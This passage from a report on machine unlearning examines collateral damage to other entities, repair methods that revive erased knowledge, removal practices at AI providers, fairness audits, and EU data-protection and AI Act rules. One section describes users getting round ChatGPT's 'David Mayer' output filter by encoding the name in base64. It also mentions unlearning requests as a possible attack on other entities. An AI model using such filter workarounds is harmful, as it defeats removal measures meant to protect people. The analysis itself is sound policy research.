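This is a one-sided projection, as in counterfactual feature steering, but applied to gradients. If g and r have a cosine of 0.6, the projected step is 80% as long as the original. The correction is exact only for a very small step and for the questions used to compute the gradients, so the knowledge that someone asked to erase can still return.

The table shows how much did return, averaged over the three domains and two unlearning methods.

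| State of the model | Llama: victims | Llama: requested | Qwen: victims | Qwen: requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.841 | 0.809 | 0.888 | 0.824 |
| After unlearning | 0.421 | 0.401 | 0.647 | 0.659 |
| After repair | 0.778 | 0.562 | 0.805 | 0.671 |

On Llama, the victims regained about 85% of what they had lost, but the requested entities also regained about 39%. The worst case was general facts with NPO, where the score for the requested entities rose from 0.294 to 0.585, undoing more than half of the removal. Someone with a legal right to that removal would have reason to object. On Qwen, the requested entities barely recovered, but they had also lost much less.

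The repair will probably bring back some of the forgotten content, because it fine-tunes the model on closely related material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that even fine-tuning on harmless data can do this, and *BLUR* (2025) found that more content returns when the new data overlaps more with what the model unlearned.

Without SAUP's safeguards, more of the knowledge meant to be erased came back. In a smaller test on demographic groups, training only to restore the victims brought their score to 0.883 and the score for the entities meant to be erased to 0.583. With all the safeguards, the scores were 0.800 and 0.367, so the victims recovered less, but more of the requested removal remained.

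A simpler defence is to test the protected entities after unlearning and repair those that got visibly worse. On Llama with NPO, this missed 5% to 18% of the entities SAUP had flagged, even when the provider asked all three questions. Some of these may not have been damaged, since SAUP flags overlap, which doesn't prove harm. The simpler repair also revived more of what the model was supposed to forget. For general facts, it raised the victims' score to 0.797, compared with 0.740 for SAUP, but it also raised the score for the entities meant to be forgotten to 0.745, close to their original 0.830.

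Both defences protect only the entities on the provider's list. In the tests, that list was the whole dataset that the victims came from, and the researchers counted only victims that the check would flag. The results therefore do not show how often the check would miss a victim in practice. A provider would probably list major religions and well-known companies, but a little-known person who overlapped with a request would get no protection.

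Unlearning less aggressively does not solve the problem either, because a provider who stopped early enough to spare the victims would remove hardly anything. In a test on demographic groups, one round of gradient ascent lowered the victims' score by 0.066 and the score of the entities requested for removal by 0.033. After eight rounds, the drops were 0.855 and 0.800.

### Does any deployed service work this way?

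The attack assumes a provider that changes a model's weights on request, for a wide range of entities. The removal procedures that large AI companies describe publicly are much narrower. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, people can ask the company to stop their personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. They must prove their identity, or show that they represent the person concerned, and the company decides case by case. The page does not mention changing the model. Anthropic also reviews requests individually, and says it has limited ability to find a particular person's information in its training data.

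In response to one complaint, OpenAI said it would filter the person's verified data out of future training runs, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). The record contains no promise to make existing models unlearn anything.

Blocking an answer has different side effects from changing the weights. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call blocking behavioural suppression and note that the information may remain recoverable. An output filter is therefore a weaker form of removal, but it cannot damage another entity through a shared representation because it leaves the weights unchanged. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, report that such filters are already widely used against harmful content, while many requirements of European data-protection law are not yet technically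 achievable in AI models.

Legal pressure could lead providers to begin altering their models on request. The privacy organisation noyb has filed a complaint with the Norwegian regulator about a ChatGPT answer that falsely accused a user of murdering two of his children. The organisation asked the regulator to order OpenAI to fine-tune its model to eliminate inaccurate results, and it lists the case as pending. Identity checks like OpenAI's would still make the attack harder, because the attacker would need permission to act for every person named in the request.

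## When is the unequal damage unfair, and how can it be measured?

Unequal damage is hardest to justify when it falls on people the system already served badly, or when another method would have erased the target equally well without it. To tell whether either is true, a developer needs results for each group from before and after the erasure, which few studies so far provide.

### People who share a name

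An output filter leaves the model unchanged, but it can still harm people who share a name with the target. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". It returned a message that it was unable to produce a response and then ended the chat, as Cuthbertson reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (2024). The names of two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, had the same effect, according to 404 Media's *Not just David Mayer*.

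The cause was an output filter, and the model's representations still contained the name. In *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user reported that ChatGPT understood the name when it was written in base64, which encodes text as other characters. *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* describes another user's test, in which ChatGPT discussed a man said to have used the name as an alias without error until it began to list his aliases.

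OpenAI soon unblocked "David Mayer" but left several other names blocked, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. Guido Scorza, whose name was also blocked, said he had filed a request for erasure under European law, though ZME Science describes the connection between the request and the block as far from confirmed.

A press report in the AI Incident Database estimates that hundreds or thousands of people are called David Mayer, and notes that they would find ChatGPT much harder to use. A teacher with a student of that name would too. An overall success rate would not reveal these difficulties. If 1,000 of 100 million users had the name and ChatGPT failed in every one of their chats, the rate would fall by 0.001 percentage points.

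### Why similarity alone does not show that a group loses more

The argument that erasure is unfair to certain groups often goes like this: damage rises with similarity to the target, similarity is correlated with group membership, and therefore some groups lose more. The conclusion doesn't follow. If the correlation between damage and similarity is r, and the correlation between similarity and membership is q, the correlation between damage and membership can be as low as

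rq − √((1 − r²)(1 − q²))

If r and q are both 0.7, which would be high for data of this kind, the result is −0.02, so the group more similar to the target could lose slightly less than everyone else.

The match threshold can cause this. Suppose a face recognition system has a threshold of 0.60 and a developer projects out one person's direction. Photographs of people in group A have a cosine of 0.3 with that direction, and two photographs of the same person score 0.85 against each other. The projection lowers this score to 0.835, so they still match. In group B the cosine is 0.1, but two photographs of the same person score 0.602 to begin with. The projection lowers this to 0.598, so they stop matching. Only group B loses matches, although group A's scores fall almost four times as far.

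Low accuracy before the erasure can also make similarity look more harmful than it is. If the target belongs to group B, most of the target's look-alikes probably do too. Even if resemblance had no effect, they would lose more matches than random people because they started closer to the threshold. This could easily happen with women, because two photographs of the same woman tended to score lower than two of the same man in the ArcFace tests described earlier.

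The bias can be in the opposite direction when the starting accuracy is very low. A model that recognises someone in 10% of pictures can lose at most 10 percentage points on that person, so a group the model already recognised poorly may appear to have suffered little damage.

### Four ways to measure the loss

Suppose that 1,000 bystanders each take the same number of tests. After an erasure, 950 of them lose 0.1 points of accuracy and 50 lose 6 points. The average loss is

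(950 × 0.1 + 50 × 6) / 1,000 = 0.395 points

Three quarters of the total loss falls on 50 people, 5% of the group, even though the loss looks harmless overall. If the system started at 98% accuracy for those 50, it now fails them four times as often.

Whether a group is worse off depends on who the 50 are. Suppose 800 of the bystanders belong to group A, which starts at 98% accuracy, and 200 belong to group B, which starts at 95%. The gap, A's accuracy minus B's, starts at 3 percentage points.

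| Who loses 6 points | Average loss | Loss in A | Loss in B | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people in A, 10 in B | 0.395 | 0.395 | 0.395 | 0 |
| 10 people in A, 40 in B | 0.395 | 0.174 | 1.280 | +1.106 |
| 50 people in A | 0.395 | 0.469 | 0.100 | −0.369 |

The average is the same in every row. The worst-group loss, the larger of the two group losses, is highest in the middle row, where B loses 1.280 points. The gap also grows most in that row, but it shrinks in the last row, which looks like an improvement even though both groups got worse. Reports should therefore always give the group losses alongside the gap. They should also exclude the erased group from the gap, whereas the parity gap in the CLIP study includes it.

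In the top row, both group measures look perfectly fair, yet 50 people lose 6 points each. Those people could be the target's look-alikes, who may not share any attribute that a developer recorded. Whether the two groups are equal also depends on the scale. A loss of 0.395 points raises the number of errors by about 20% in A but 8% in B, because A started with fewer errors.

To find the look-alikes, the developer can estimate loss as a function of similarity:

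loss = f(similarity to the target) + g(starting score) + group difference

Here f and g are curves fitted to the data, and f shows how much more a look-alike loses than a dissimilar person who started equally far from the threshold. For face recognition, the starting score is more informative than starting accuracy, because many people match every time but by different margins.

The group difference in this formula is only the part that similarity and starting score do not explain. If B loses 1.1 points more than A because its members started closer to the threshold, the adjusted difference could be zero, even though B's loss is no smaller. A developer needs to publish both figures, because the adjusted figure alone would hide this disparity.

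### How an audit could work

An audit that separates appearance from group membership could run as follows for face recognition:

1. Choose equal numbers of targets from each group, matched by how well the original model recognises them. Erase them one at a time, starting from the original model each time.
2. For each target, select look-alikes, demographic peers who do not look like the target, and random controls from other groups. Match the three sets by starting score.
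3. Stop every run at the same level of forgetting, for instance when the model matches 5% of the pairs of new photographs of the target. If a method never reaches that level, report this instead of comparing its damage.
4. Run the same amount of extra training without erasing anybody, to show how much of the change comes from the training itself.
5. Test everyone on new photographs, and count both missed matches and false matches, first at the old threshold and then at a recalibrated one.

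Comparing look-alikes with the peers who look different shows the effect of appearance, and comparing those peers with the random controls shows the effect of group membership. Including look-alikes from other groups would also help, but there may be very few of them because false matches are much more common between strangers of the same age, sex and race.

The photographs used to match people by starting score should not also be the baseline for measuring the loss. Some people will score high or low by luck, and their scores will move back towards normal in the next test whether or not anyone has been erased.

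Erasing targets from every group matters because one group may be fragile whoever the target is. Suppose an audit finds these average losses, in points:

| Person erased | Loss in A | Loss in B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in A | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Someone in B | 0.2 | 1.4 |

B loses 1.2 points more than A when the erased person is from B, and 0.4 points more when the erased person is from A. The average of these differences, 0.8 points, is B's general disadvantage. The other 0.4 of the 1.2 points is the extra loss for belonging to the erased person's group, which A's members also suffer when one of them is erased. A developer who erased only people from B might wrongly attribute all 1.2 points to the shared group.

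None of the demographic tests described earlier supports this calculation. EMMA balanced its erased celebrities by gender and ethnicity but pooled their bias scores, and Seesaw-CF mostly edited facts about white men.

The number of targets limits precision more than the number of photographs does. If the average loss typically varies by 2 points from one target to the next, testing five targets per group leaves an uncertainty of about 0.9 points, however many photographs the developer uses. With 20 targets per group, the uncertainty falls to about 0.45 points, still too large to confirm the 0.4-point effect in the table.

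The results also have to be weighted by each group's share of erasure requests. If 90% of requests came from B, the average loss per erasure would be 1.36 points in B and 0.24 in A. With the opposite mix, the losses would be 1.04 in B and 0.56 in A. The same method can therefore become less fair when the mix of people requesting erasure changes.

The same design works for image generators, using the share of recognisable pictures instead of matches, and for language models, using the share of correct answers.

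### Who should bear the cost?

Measurement does not settle which loss is acceptable. Suppose a developer can choose between three methods, with the same two groups as before:

| Method | Target still recognised (%) | Loss in A | Loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Q | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| R | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Someone who gives priority to the person requesting erasure would choose P. They would argue that the request concerns that person's own face or history, and that other people have no claim to a more accurate system at the requester's expense. This argument is persuasive for losses that retraining without the person's data would also have caused, because bystanders then lose only a benefit that came from someone else's data. It is much weaker for damage caused by the erasure method, since a bystander who gets misidentified has not consented and the requester may have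 a less harmful remedy. In a face recognition system that searches a gallery, for example, the operator can often delete the person's entry without changing anyone else's embeddings.

A developer who cared only about treating bystanders equally would choose Q, since both groups lose the same amount. But that would leave both groups worse off than R would, which philosophers call levelling down. Equal treatment is more plausible as a way to choose between methods that do about the same total damage.

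Someone who gives priority to groups already served worse would choose R, which leaves B at 94.9%, the highest of the three. A lost point arguably matters more to people who already face more errors. But a group's average can hide differences between its members. A's average loss of 0.5 points under R could mean that 50 people lose 8 points each while the other 750 lose nothing. Some of those 50 may have been recognised worse than most people in B from the start, yet a rule based on group averages would give them no priority. The requester also bears part of the burden, since R leaves them recognisable in 10% of cases.

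All three positions assume that losing accuracy harms the person concerned. It does harm someone trying to unlock a phone, but someone on a police watchlist may benefit from a missed match, and for a passer-by, the serious harm is a false match. An audit that counts only missed matches could therefore rank the groups by harm in the wrong order.

I think the case for the requester justifies some loss to others, but not a loss that another method would avoid while erasing the target equally well. The comparison of MACE with ESD on celebrities showed that such methods sometimes exist.

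### What European data-protection law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives a person the right to the erasure of personal data "concerning him or her". The Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations, tasks in the public interest, and public health. The text reproduced by DATUREX also lists exceptions for legal claims, and for archiving, research and statistics where erasure would seriously impair their aims. None of these exceptions mentions a loss of accuracy for other people.

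The GDPR's accuracy rule gives bystanders a little more protection. Article 5(1)(d), which the Carter Center quotes, requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct data that is inaccurate given what they use it for. Article 16 gives people a matching right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected, as ISW Legal's *Right to rectification* sets out.

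If an erasure leads a system to record a bystander under someone else's name, that record looks like inaccurate personal data, and the bystander could ask for a correction. These articles less clearly help someone the system merely fails to recognise, since there may be no false record to correct. They also deal with one person's data at a time and set no standard for comparing error rates between people or groups.

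The GDPR may change. In October 2026, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position for amending it that would keep the existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act deals with accuracy and bias more directly, but mainly for systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's text, requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. The article does not specify how errors may be distributed, so a system that lost 0.395 points on average might still meet its declared accuracy even if 50 people lost 6 points each.

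*Article 10*, in the European Commission's consolidated version, requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take measures against them. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system will be used on. These rules fit cases where many members of one group have their data deleted before retraining. They fit less well when a developer projects a direction out of a finished model, because the edit causes the damage and the data sets may not have changed.

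*Article 13*, also in the European Commission's version, comes closest to imposing a duty to report unequal damage. It requires the instructions to describe the system's performance for specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used, but only "when appropriate". None of the three articles mentions erasure or the people it affects indirectly.

Many of the systems discussed so far would not count as high-risk in any case. The European Commission's *Biometrics* guidance counts remote identification as high-risk, such as searching a database for a face from a security camera, but not unlocking a phone, logging in to a bank account or controlling access to a building. It also gives examples of systems that sort people by age or gender but are not high-risk, so a classifier with labels like "young woman" could fall outside these rules too.

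The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as remote identification and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation does not specify whether erasing people from a model would be such a change.

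Article 4a of the same regulation removes one obstacle to an audit. Comparing losses by ethnicity requires special-category data, whose use the GDPR strictly limits. The article now allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A developer who wanted to repeat the audit after every round of erasures would have to plan for this deletion.

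Article 4a extends this permission, under the same conditions, to other AI systems and models, which would include chatbots and image generators. It states that it creates no obligation to look for bias in those systems.
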